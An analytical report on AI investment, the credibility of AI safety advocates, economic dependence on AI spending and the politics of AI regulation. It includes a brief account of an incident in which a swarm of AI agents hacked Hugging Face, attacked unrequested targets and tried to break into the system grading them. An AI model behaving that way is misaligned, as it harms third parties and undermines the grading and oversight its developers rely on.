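OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 was a small test of this argument, without a crash. Altman had said beforehand that the model made him feel "useless relative to the AI". It set benchmark records, but users ran into bugs and usage limits, and many were angry that OpenAI had shut off its older models without warning. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 was not much bigger than its predecessors, so nobody should have expected a leap. Its time horizon fit METR's existing trend. But many people decided that AI was reaching its limits, and Leicht was already getting questions from policymakers about the "flop".

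On August 9, David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced his reasoning. He argued that people who feared a "rapid take-off" had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but that several companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, went further and said that the idea of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong".

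Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead, but this showed only that a take-off had not yet happened, and he conceded that the situation could change. Close competition is not reassuring either, since rivals afraid of falling behind have less time to test their models. Krishnan's claim has held up much worse, since time horizons have grown even faster than before. Mowshowitz complained at the time, in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, that officials defined "imminent" very narrowly when challenged but made policy as if AGI were certainly decades away.

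Late in 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or promote AI safety for MIT Technology Review. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that most of them had come to expect dangerous AI slightly later than before. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. The interviewees saw talk of a bubble as a minor setback, but worried that Washington's reaction to it would endanger recent progress on regulation, such as California's AI safety law, SB 53. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, called the statements by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

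Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that many people should be working on the problem even if AGI were possible only within 30 years. On this view, the concern is that someone will build such systems before people know how to control them. If learning to control them takes 20 years, people have started too late whether AGI is 5 or 10 years away.

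Russell's reply answers the claim that a delay makes the danger unreal, but it doesn't protect the reputations of advocates who used early dates to get attention. Listeners can fairly hold those dates against them. The interviews also reveal little about Leicht's main worry, which concerned policymakers, because people who have devoted their careers to AI safety are the least likely to be put off by one disappointing product.

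### Whether the loss would be deserved

Some critics think advocates ought to lose credibility if there is a crash. One of them, writing for fellow effective altruists in late 2025, hoped a crash would make the movement examine its judgment, as many members had after the collapse of FTX. This critic thought the movement shared investors' optimism about what AI could do, so a crash would be a strong sign that both were wrong.

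The critic expected some people to excuse their old predictions by reinterpreting them until they came out right, and others to move the date. The forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus had already slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. When the time came, he said this was true at Anthropic and some other companies, then clarified that he meant many teams, not all.

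The critic acknowledged that investors were not betting on AGI. Most expected AI to be a useful office tool. But if AI wasn't even worth paying for in an office, the critic argued, it must be very far from AGI. Success in an office, however, wouldn't show that AI was close to AGI. A computer that can't play chess is clearly not close to human intelligence, but Deep Blue could play chess very well in 1996 and was not close either.

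The best argument for drawing conclusions about AI's capability from a crash works only if share prices fall because customers find AI useless. Anthropic's revenue growth has made that much harder to believe. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so Dario Amodei's prediction about AI-written code was too early but not absurd.

The critic also cited a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. One reader objected that many of those respondents might still put the chance above 10%. The reader argued that a 10% chance of something so important would easily justify the few hundred people and few hundred million dollars a year then devoted to it. Others replied that the same money might prevent a nuclear war, and that some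 safety proposals would do harm if AGI were not coming. For example, a law that paused AI development might hold back medical research for no benefit. A 10% chance therefore justifies research into controlling AI more easily than it justifies such restrictions.

Other critics regard both hopeful and fearful talk of AGI as marketing. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that powerful AI is inevitable. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also argues that existential warnings help prop up the industry's portrayal of AI as supremely capable. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* says the industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity.

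In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus thinks the warnings backfired. Amodei had refused to let the US military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, reacted angrily and signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because safety advocates had helped convince Washington that language models would change the world.

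AI companies profit when people believe their products are immensely powerful, but the claim can still be true. Some people who make it have no AI products to sell, such as Russell, who is an academic. Amodei does, but he was already working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Advocates who relied on the companies' boasts deserve to lose some credibility if the boasts prove false, while those who relied on measurements such as METR's should be judged by whether the measurements prove accurate.

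### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In September 2026, critics accused AI companies of issuing warnings because the companies were in financial trouble. This was almost the opposite of the argument that financial trouble would discredit the warnings.

The dispute began on September 9, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that the chance of AI killing everyone was above 10%. Three days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed with Amodei. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon agreed too.

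Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

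He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier developer, companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He did not propose a halt, but he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Commentators quickly suggested other motives. Huxiu's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), a Chinese commentary, found a selfish interest on both sides of the debate:

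| Who | Position in September 2026 | Alleged interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow down | A reputation for safety would raise Anthropic's price in its stock offering |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slow down | Safety was a good excuse to postpone a stock offering while losses were high |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Slow down | His company was behind and could catch up |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Speed up | He sells the chips |
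| Donald Trump, US president | Speed up | He wanted to stay ahead of China and to play down complaints about electricity prices before the midterm elections |

Burry, who had accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits, called the appeal self-serving. According to the Chinese finance site JRJ (2026), he said that a slowdown would protect the leading companies from fast-growing rivals and that talk of danger kept investors excited before a stock offering. He also said there was nothing to slow down, because language models are not AGI. The journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols suggested that OpenAI wanted to save money on research (Tangermann, 2026). Kahan (2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, accepted that the dangers were real but noted that Silicon Valley had discovered them just as its money was running out.

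The accusation fits OpenAI best. *Time is running out for the AI house of cards* (Howell, 2026) cites a leaked company presentation that showed OpenAI running out of money in 2028 and spending $278 billion more than it took in by 2030. Altman did postpone the company's stock offering, saying that the safety situation made it an "ill-advised moment to go public".

The claim that warnings about AI are an excuse to save money on research fits Anthropic poorly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and had just had two profitable quarters. It was also paying premium prices for short-term computing power, which a company trying to cut research spending would be unlikely to do. Google had even less need of an excuse because it had advertising profits.

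The critics also contradict one another. Burry thought warnings attract investors, while Howell thought they would scare investors away from a company that admitted such liabilities. Anthropic's record stock offering came two months after Amodei's essay, so the warning did not ruin its prospects. The offering doesn't prove the warning was a sales pitch, because revenue growth like Anthropic's would have attracted investors anyway.

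A better test of the warnings is which parts outsiders could check. Hugging Face is an independent company, and METR published its own investigation of the attack, so the account of it doesn't depend on Amodei's word. METR's later assessment also supported his claim that progress at Anthropic had sped up, although the public can't see most of the evidence. Nobody has confirmed his forecast about the internet, and the writer Cory Doctorow argued that the industry and the press were exaggerating the danger of the recent hacks.

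MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026) described the model behind the hack as badly trained rather than too clever, and asked whether the companies were trying to reduce the risk or to limit the damage to their reputations. But a capable model that learned the wrong aims in training is what safety researchers mean by a misaligned model. The criticism is stronger against Amodei's proposal that everyone slow down, since a company that trains its models badly might need to fix its own methods first. Amodei answered that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

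People who distrust the executives can still take the danger seriously. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first, and concludes that governments, not companies, should enforce the rules. He compares evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, also sees the incidents as reasons for fear and aggressive regulation. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wants attention on data centers and military AI instead.

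The White House's position shifted that autumn, at least on paper. On September 14, Trump telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and called the fears of runaway AI a hoax. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), his administration had by November issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that advocated steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators. Within about 15 months, advocates therefore seem to have regained some of the credibility they lost over GPT-5. More capable models and publicized hacks probably did more to restore it than silence would have. Credibility might take longer to recover during a long bust with no new incidents.

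Amodei's forecast also has a date that critics can check. If a crash came before September 2027 and no swarm had shown that it could take over the internet, many people would take both as proof that he was wrong about the danger in general.

### What a fall in share prices can show

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, how long they must wait for the money and how much risk they will accept. Any of these can change while AI's capabilities stay the same.

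| Why AI shares fall | What follows about capability | What follows about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates rise | Nothing | Nothing directly |
| Developers cut prices to win customers | Nothing, though more people will use AI | Misuse may become easier |
| Someone finds a much cheaper way to build models | More developers can build capable models | It probably increases |
| Customers find AI unreliable | It is weaker than investors thought, at least at office work | Some dangers are further off |
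| New models stop improving | Progress has stalled, perhaps temporarily | People have more time, but can still misuse existing models |
| A serious accident leads to strict laws | Little | It was greater than investors thought |

A bust would be evidence against the view that AI will become dangerous soon only if it were caused by unreliable products or a stall in progress. A bust caused by an accident would support that view, even though share prices might fall in the same way. Investors are also erratic judges of technical news. Leicht thinks they overreacted to DeepSeek's cheap model and underreacted to OpenAI's first reasoning models, which mattered more.

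Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within a few years, and that the chance of a crash is 20% if AGI is that close and 40% if it isn't. If a crash then happens and they don't know the cause, their estimate of the chance of AGI should fall to (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 5%. If they had instead put the chance of a crash at 10% with AGI that close and 40% without it, their estimate should fall to just under 3%. An unexplained crash should therefore make a reasonable person somewhat less worried, but nowhere near certain that the danger was imaginary. Someone who can look up METR's latest measurements should rely on those instead, because METR tests directly what models can do.

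Proof that AI is unreliable at work would offer limited reassurance about its dangers, because an attacker may need only one success, while a business needs an agent that succeeds nearly every time. An agent that succeeds at a fifth of its attempts would be useless as a bookkeeper. But if it made ten independent attempts to break into a computer network, each with the same 20% chance of success, it would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Developers may also use some of the most dangerous systems only internally, so customers' complaints would reveal little about them.

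Advocates have to apply this reasoning to booms as well as busts. If a crash is weak evidence that AI is harmless, then the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spent during the boom were weak evidence that it would be powerful. Leicht says advocates cited such sums repeatedly, and those who did will have the most trouble explaining why a bust doesn't count against them.

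## How dependence on AI spending affects safety regulation

A government that believes the warnings about AI may still hesitate to act on them if its economy depends on AI spending. A strict safety rule could delay new models and make data centers less profitable. Companies would then build less, growth would slow, and share prices, pensions and tax receipts would fall. Voters might blame whoever passed the rule, even if share prices fell for some other reason. Even honest officials may therefore avoid such a rule if they fear a recession before the next election.

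It is easier to show that the US economy depends on AI spending than to show that this dependence is what holds officials back.

### How AI spending enters GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. Statisticians usually calculate it from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the spending figures include foreign goods. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center in Texas, and $60 million of that pays for servers from Asia. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by only $40 million. The subtraction is large for AI. American companies design most of the chips, but *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that factories in Taiwan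 and South Korea make most of them and that much of the server assembly also happens abroad.

The best-known estimate, by Harvard economist Jason Furman, leaves this step out. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. Without those categories, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). A small sector can account for most of a country's growth if it grows fast while little else does. For example, a sector that makes up 4% of the economy and grows 30% in a year adds 1.2 percentage points to GDP growth.

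Furman's figure covers all software and computers, not just AI. Companies had also rushed to import goods before new tariffs, which held down total growth in that period and made any one category's share of it look bigger. Furman thought the economy would have grown even without the boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries might have made up about half of the lost growth.

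Estimates that subtract imports are much lower. Peerlabs (2026) collected several for 2025. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), develops a method for individual quarters, and Axios (2026) published the resulting figures. All but Furman's are in percentage points of annual growth.

| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
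|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | Not estimated |
| MRB Partners | 2025 | 0.9 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Joseph Politano | 2025 | Not given | 0.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Not given | About 0 |
| Federal Reserve staff | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Federal Reserve staff | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | 0.73 |

The economy grew at a 2.1% rate in the first quarter of 2026, so by the last estimate AI accounted for about a third of growth. But Soto and colleagues had to guess which spending was for AI. For instance, they overstated AI's share by counting all software and all power plants, and understated it by leaving out networking equipment.

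US economic growth rose to 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in information-processing equipment grew at a 37.4% rate, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton thought AI's net contribution was "more modest" than that rate suggests because of imports. He attributed most of the rise in growth from the previous quarter to companies building up stocks of unsold goods.

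Press reports also compare AI investment, at 3.6% of GDP, with the railroads, at 2.2%, but the 3.6% is a projection. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimated that completing 183 gigawatts of US data centers by 2032 and starting on others would cost $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. For 2026, he expected Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to invest more than $800 billion, or about 2.7% of a $30 trillion economy. That figure includes some spending abroad and on things other than AI, but excludes other companies' spending. AI investment is therefore probably close to the railroads' share of GDP now, and would far exceed it only if the boom continues for years.

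### Households and banks

Many people who have never used a chatbot have money in AI companies. In 2025, 62% of Americans told Gallup they owned stocks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. In another survey, about 54% of people with incomes between $30,000 and $80,000 had investment accounts. The 20 largest companies made up 52% of the S&P 500's value, so anyone with an ordinary index fund has a good deal of money in AI companies. These surveys don't measure how much stock each person owns, and the richest tenth of households own most of the shares.

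People spend more when their shares rise. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimated in August that GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower if real household wealth stopped growing in 2026. A fall of about 7% in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to keep wealth flat. The lost GDP growth would be nearly as large as AI investment's contribution in the first quarter of 2026, and almost five times its contribution in the quarter before. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, likewise attributes the third quarter's strong consumer spending mainly to stock gains.

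A government concerned about economic growth therefore has at least as much reason to worry about share prices as about data center construction. Share prices can also fall the day a politician proposes a rule, long before any company cancels a project.

The Federal Reserve estimated in November 2026 that the largest US banks also had close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That sum includes loans to technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities, so a bust limited to AI would leave much of it intact.

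Dependence on AI would shrink if the boom ended slowly. Baker argues that AI is drawing builders and money away from other investment. Construction of business structures other than data centers has been falling since early 2025, and some companies can't find workers. Other industries could hire workers that AI companies no longer needed, but that shift would take time, and a crash would leave little time for it.

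### What officials said about growth

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, stated the fear most clearly. On November 24, 2025, he cited a press report that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and wrote, "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." The Federal Reserve economists later estimated a share far below half for that quarter after subtracting imports, but officials who believe the larger figure will base their decisions on it.

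Sacks had taken a tougher line earlier that month. On November 5, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing, meaning a promise to cover lenders' losses if OpenAI couldn't pay. This would have let OpenAI borrow more cheaply, because lenders could have turned to taxpayers for repayment. The remark caused an uproar, and within hours Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. Sacks announced the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major frontier developers, and if one failed, others would take its place. Altman also said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers, though he acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for chip factories.

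Sacks's two statements are consistent, because one company can fail without causing a recession if its rivals take over its customers and chips. His promise is much less convincing for a crash that hits all five companies at once, which is what he warned about on November 24.

*A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Schmid, the Kansas City Federal Reserve president, wanted policymakers to compare AI spending with earlier booms, because trouble in so large a sector can spread to the whole economy. In *金融稳定应成为美联储AI议程核心* (2026), Brian Judge, who studies finance and democracy at Berkeley, expects a credit crisis to put enormous pressure on the Federal Reserve to guarantee data center debt, much as it supported money market funds in 2020. He thinks such a rescue could destroy what remains of the central bank's independence, because AI is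 even less popular than Wall Street was in 2007.

Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to rule out a rescue in advance. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, argues that companies and investors may be taking larger risks because they assume taxpayers will save them, as in 2008. The difficulty is that a later Congress can break the promise, and investors know it. (Whether the government could attach safety conditions to a rescue is a question for the next section.)

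None of these people used AI's economic importance as a reason to weaken safety rules. Schmid and Judge took it as a reason to watch the industry's finances more closely. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh has had his staff prepare for outcomes ranging from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026). A government that depends on AI has some reason to prevent a serious accident, since one could also bring share prices down.

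### The campaign against state laws

The federal government has passed few AI rules, so the fight over regulation has been mostly about preemption, or federal action that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Leicht sees that defeat as a sign that populists on both the right and the left are hostile to technology companies.

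In November, Trump asked Congress to try again to override state AI laws. He said that overregulation by the states threatened investment that was driving growth, and that China would catch up. Congress did not act, and on December 11 he signed an executive order instead. In it, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered onerous. He also wrote that AI companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation", and described a race with adversaries for supremacy. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the laws stay in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

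In September 2026, according to Parekh, Trump was still arguing that regulation would hurt innovation and help China. At the United Nations that month, he rejected any "globalist" plan to control AI. Officials have talked about China at least as much as they have about growth.

### Fear of a crash or some other motive

A government could reject safety rules for reasons other than fear of a crash. It might want to stay ahead of China, listen to companies that lobby it, or believe that AI will do far more good than harm. The same official could have all of these reasons. Private memos might show which ones drove a decision, but they usually stay private for years. Until then, the best evidence comes from cases where the different motives would lead to different decisions.

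Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and months before Furman's estimate. Fear of losing AI's contribution to growth can hardly explain that decision, though it may have hardened the policy later. If that fear were the main motive, the White House should also have become more hostile to safety measures as the economy grew more dependent on AI and share prices fell. Instead, by November 2026, the month the S&P 500 entered a correction, the administration had issued an accord endorsing steps similar to outside evaluation of frontier developers. But endorsing such steps costs companies little, so the accord is weak evidence of what the White House would do if a rule were expensive.

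Trade policy offers mixed evidence on whether the administration puts AI spending ahead of other goals. AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, and Axios reports that the administration has largely spared them from its broad tariffs. Tariffs are Trump's signature economic policy, so the exception shows how much he wants AI construction to continue. But owners of American chips abroad lost customers because of the November 2026 rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of those chips. A government worried only about AI revenue would have avoided that. Rivalry with China explains the rule well, but it doesn't explain why Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

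Europe has few large AI developers and gets much less of its growth from building data centers than the United States does, yet the European Union has delayed some of the main rules in its AI Act. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gave as a reason that if the United States and China had all the leading companies, Europe might have the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate. Governments can evidently regulate AI lightly because they hope for a boom, as well as for fear of losing one.

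The influence of lobbying is the hardest to separate from officials' other motives, because companies warn that rules will eliminate jobs and help China, which officials may already fear. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than $100 million to spend on elections. A researcher could compare legislators who received such money with colleagues who did not but whose districts depend just as much on AI. If the first group voted against safety rules more often, lobbying would be the more likely explanation. If both groups voted alike, fear for the local economy would be more likely. Nobody can make this comparison yet because Congress has voted on AI safety so rarely. The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation was too lopsided to show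 a difference between the groups.

In his executive order, Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave most state rules on data centers in place. Data center rules can stop construction directly, so exempting most of them suggests that keeping up AI spending was not the White House's main concern.

### Which rules dependence blocks

Dependence on AI spending does not seem to prevent all regulation. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, even though its budget probably depends on AI more than any other state's, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia all have their headquarters there and the state taxes gains on shares as ordinary income. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

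SB 53 is also cheap to obey. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Alphabet spent on capital investment about every two and a half minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophes and required them to be able to shut their models down. He said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out large models regardless of how people used them, but his record on the two bills is consistent with the idea that governments dependent on AI spending block rules that are expensive for developers and allow cheap ones.

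The record elsewhere fits it less well:

| Rule | Likely effect on AI spending | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports (California's SB 53) | Very small | In force |
| Evaluations, fines and limits on market access (EU AI Act) | Small, unless regulators block a major model | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Safety tests for AI models (Trahan and Obernolte's bill) | Small, mostly through delays | No vote |
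| A compulsory "kill switch" (Lieu's bill) | Small | Stalled for lack of interest |
| A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development (Sanders and Casar's bill) | Very large | Not passed |

The testing bill has stalled, although it should have had a good chance if dependence on AI spending blocked only expensive rules. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted it in April 2026, on the day Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. Five months later, Parekh reports, it was on hold with dozens of other safety proposals, and the chairman of the House committee responsible for it did not expect a vote on AI before 2027. Something other than the bill's cost must be holding it up, and lobbying, party politics and Congress's general slowness are all plausible causes.

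The European Commission can now fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's current revenue of roughly $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Reuters reported on December 4 that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, and the Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people.

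Public opinion gives politicians a reason to regulate even during a boom. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. A New York Times poll found that 61% of likely voters opposed building the data centers that power AI. If that figure and Gallup's 62% for stock ownership held for the same population, at least 23% of people would both own stocks and oppose the data centers. Owning shares evidently doesn't make everyone support the industry, perhaps because people notice a rise in their electricity bills sooner than a small gain in their pensions.

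Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, when AI companies were spending more than ever. If the dependence argument is right, politicians would not dare to impose such a ban. But proposing a bill carries little risk for its sponsors, so this one shows only that dependence doesn't stop politicians from proposing drastic measures. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI systems that build better AI.

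The direct cost of a moderately expensive rule might be smaller than officials fear. The Federal Reserve economists estimate that imports offset 81% of AI investment's contribution to growth in the last quarter of 2025 and 38% in the first quarter of 2026. If a rule reduced US investment by $100 billion a year and imports fell in the same proportions, GDP would fall by between $19 billion and $62 billion, or at most about 0.2%. The damage could be far greater if investors took the rule as the first of many and share prices fell.

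Dependence on AI spending therefore seems likely to seriously hinder a pause or a cap on computing power, but only slightly hinder requirements for published safety plans, incident reports and tests. If the European Commission kept a leading model off the market, that would be the hardest test so far of whether safety rules can withstand this dependence, because the developer would lose its European customers and not just pay a fine.

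## The argument that a market correction would open the way to regulation

If governments avoid costly safety rules because they depend on AI spending, a collapse in that spending would remove much of their reason for doing so. Remmelt Ellen, an organizer who has worked with the protest group Stop AI, has argued since 2024 that such a collapse would give people a rare chance to restrict AI companies. The argument only holds for a bust, because a correction can leave the largest AI companies still able to afford to lobby and build, as it did when the S&P 500 entered one in November 2026.

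### Ellen's argument

AI companies have political influence partly because they spend money on lobbying and campaigns, and partly because officials and journalists believe they are building the future. Ellen expects a crash to reduce both the spending and the belief. Executives would be busy trying to save their companies, politicians would gain less by listening to them, and journalists would start criticizing companies they had praised. Ellen thinks this period would be short, so campaigners would have to organize before it began.

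The restrictions Ellen wants include limits on compute, bans on scraping data, worker protections, product liability, and a requirement that independent auditors approve a model before its release. Few of these rules target catastrophic risk directly. Ellen expects that after a crash the public will doubt that AGI is possible, which would leave little support for a law against its dangers. But artists, environmentalists, privacy campaigners, some Christians and families hurt by deepfakes have their own complaints about AI, and together they might get rules passed that make general-purpose models hard to sell.

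In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), Ellen argued that the AI safety community could not lead such a coalition. Its members had mostly tried to influence companies and governments from the inside, and few had experience in civil disobedience or in uniting groups that usually oppose one another. Many of those groups also distrusted anyone who had worked with AI companies. Ellen therefore proposed funding a separate movement.

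One reader asked why anyone would write such a post without saying what people should do. Ellen replied that experienced organizers were working on a plan and promised a summary in about a month. The argument suggests that an opportunity might come, but until someone has a plan, it doesn't show that anyone could use it.

Another reader doubted that the opportunity would come, predicting that richer companies would buy the failed ones, people would go on using AI, and only investors would be outraged. Ellen answered that the failure of one leading company would make investors lose faith in the others. The reader partly agreed and put the chance of such a chain of failures at 25%. Ellen also conceded that a crash alone would not stop AI companies, and worried that researchers with cheap chips and no investors to please might discover more efficient designs. By Ellen's account, then, much of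 the safety benefit depends on whether new laws pass.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments suddenly act on some issues after ignoring them for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington. He concluded that major changes usually need three things at once:

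- Officials see a problem that they think the government should solve.
- Specialists have a workable proposal ready, often after years of argument.
- The political moment is favorable, for instance because of an election, a change in public mood or the weakening of an interest group.

Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. It closes when attention moves on, when officials feel they have done enough, or when nobody has a proposal to offer. Successful advocates often prepare their proposal long before the window opens, then present it as the answer to whatever problem has just appeared.

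Ellen's argument is mainly about political timing. A bust would probably weaken the industry's lobbying and worsen the public mood. But officials would see the problem as lost savings, lost jobs and perhaps fraud. Safety advocates would have to persuade them that the recklessness behind the crash also made AI dangerous.

| Proposal | How ready it is | How well a crash would support it |
|---|---|---|
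| Data on who has lent to AI companies | Bill in the Senate | Very well |
| Separate owners for AI models and data centers | Policy paper | Well, if joint ownership had led to overbuilding |
| Published safety plans and incident reports | California's SB 53 could be a model | Partly, if companies had hidden their problems |
| Safety tests for AI models | Trahan and Obernolte's bill | Poorly |
| A compulsory "kill switch" | Lieu's bill | Poorly |
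| A ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar's bill | Anger would help, but doubts about AI's abilities would hurt |

Safety advocates therefore have proposals, but most don't address the problem that a crash would create. Passing a bill would also require either the president's support or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to override his veto, and Donald Trump's term lasts until January 2029.

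### What Congress did after earlier crashes

| Law | What had gone wrong | Main requirements | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, 1933 | Companies and banks had sold securities with false or missing information | Sellers must disclose the facts investors need | 43 months after the 1929 crash |
| Securities Exchange Act, 1934 | Traders had manipulated prices and bought shares with too much borrowed money | Regular company reports, limits on borrowing, and a new regulator, the SEC | 55 months after the 1929 crash |
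| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Enron and WorldCom had falsified their accounts | Executives must vouch for their accounts, and a new board oversees auditors | 8 months after Enron's bankruptcy |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Lenders had sold bad mortgages, and large banks had taken risks that endangered the financial system | A consumer protection agency, a council to watch for systemic risk, and rules for derivatives | 22 months after Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy |

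Each law addressed the financial wrong that the crash had exposed. The dot-com bust is the most relevant case because it also involved a new technology. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after the Nasdaq had been falling for more than two years, and the Senate acted only after WorldCom admitted its fraud, so falling share prices alone did not produce the law. It changed how all public companies report their finances, but it did not regulate what internet companies could build.

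In May 2000, two months after the Nasdaq's peak, the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a law to protect privacy online. By Kingdon's account, the law should have been easier to pass once the industry weakened. Instead, the commission's new chairman said in October 2001 that it no longer wanted such a law, and none passed during the slump. The change of administration and the September 11 attacks make it hard to know how much the bust mattered, but it clearly wasn't enough to get a law passed. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash* warns that a crash would push AI companies, too, to look for more exploitative ways to make money.

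The New Deal is better evidence for Ellen's argument. In 1935, after several heavily indebted electricity groups had collapsed, Congress passed a law that broke up many of the holding companies that owned power utilities. That law was also a response to financial abuse, but it changed who controlled an essential technology. A similar law for AI could affect safety by changing who controls the chips.

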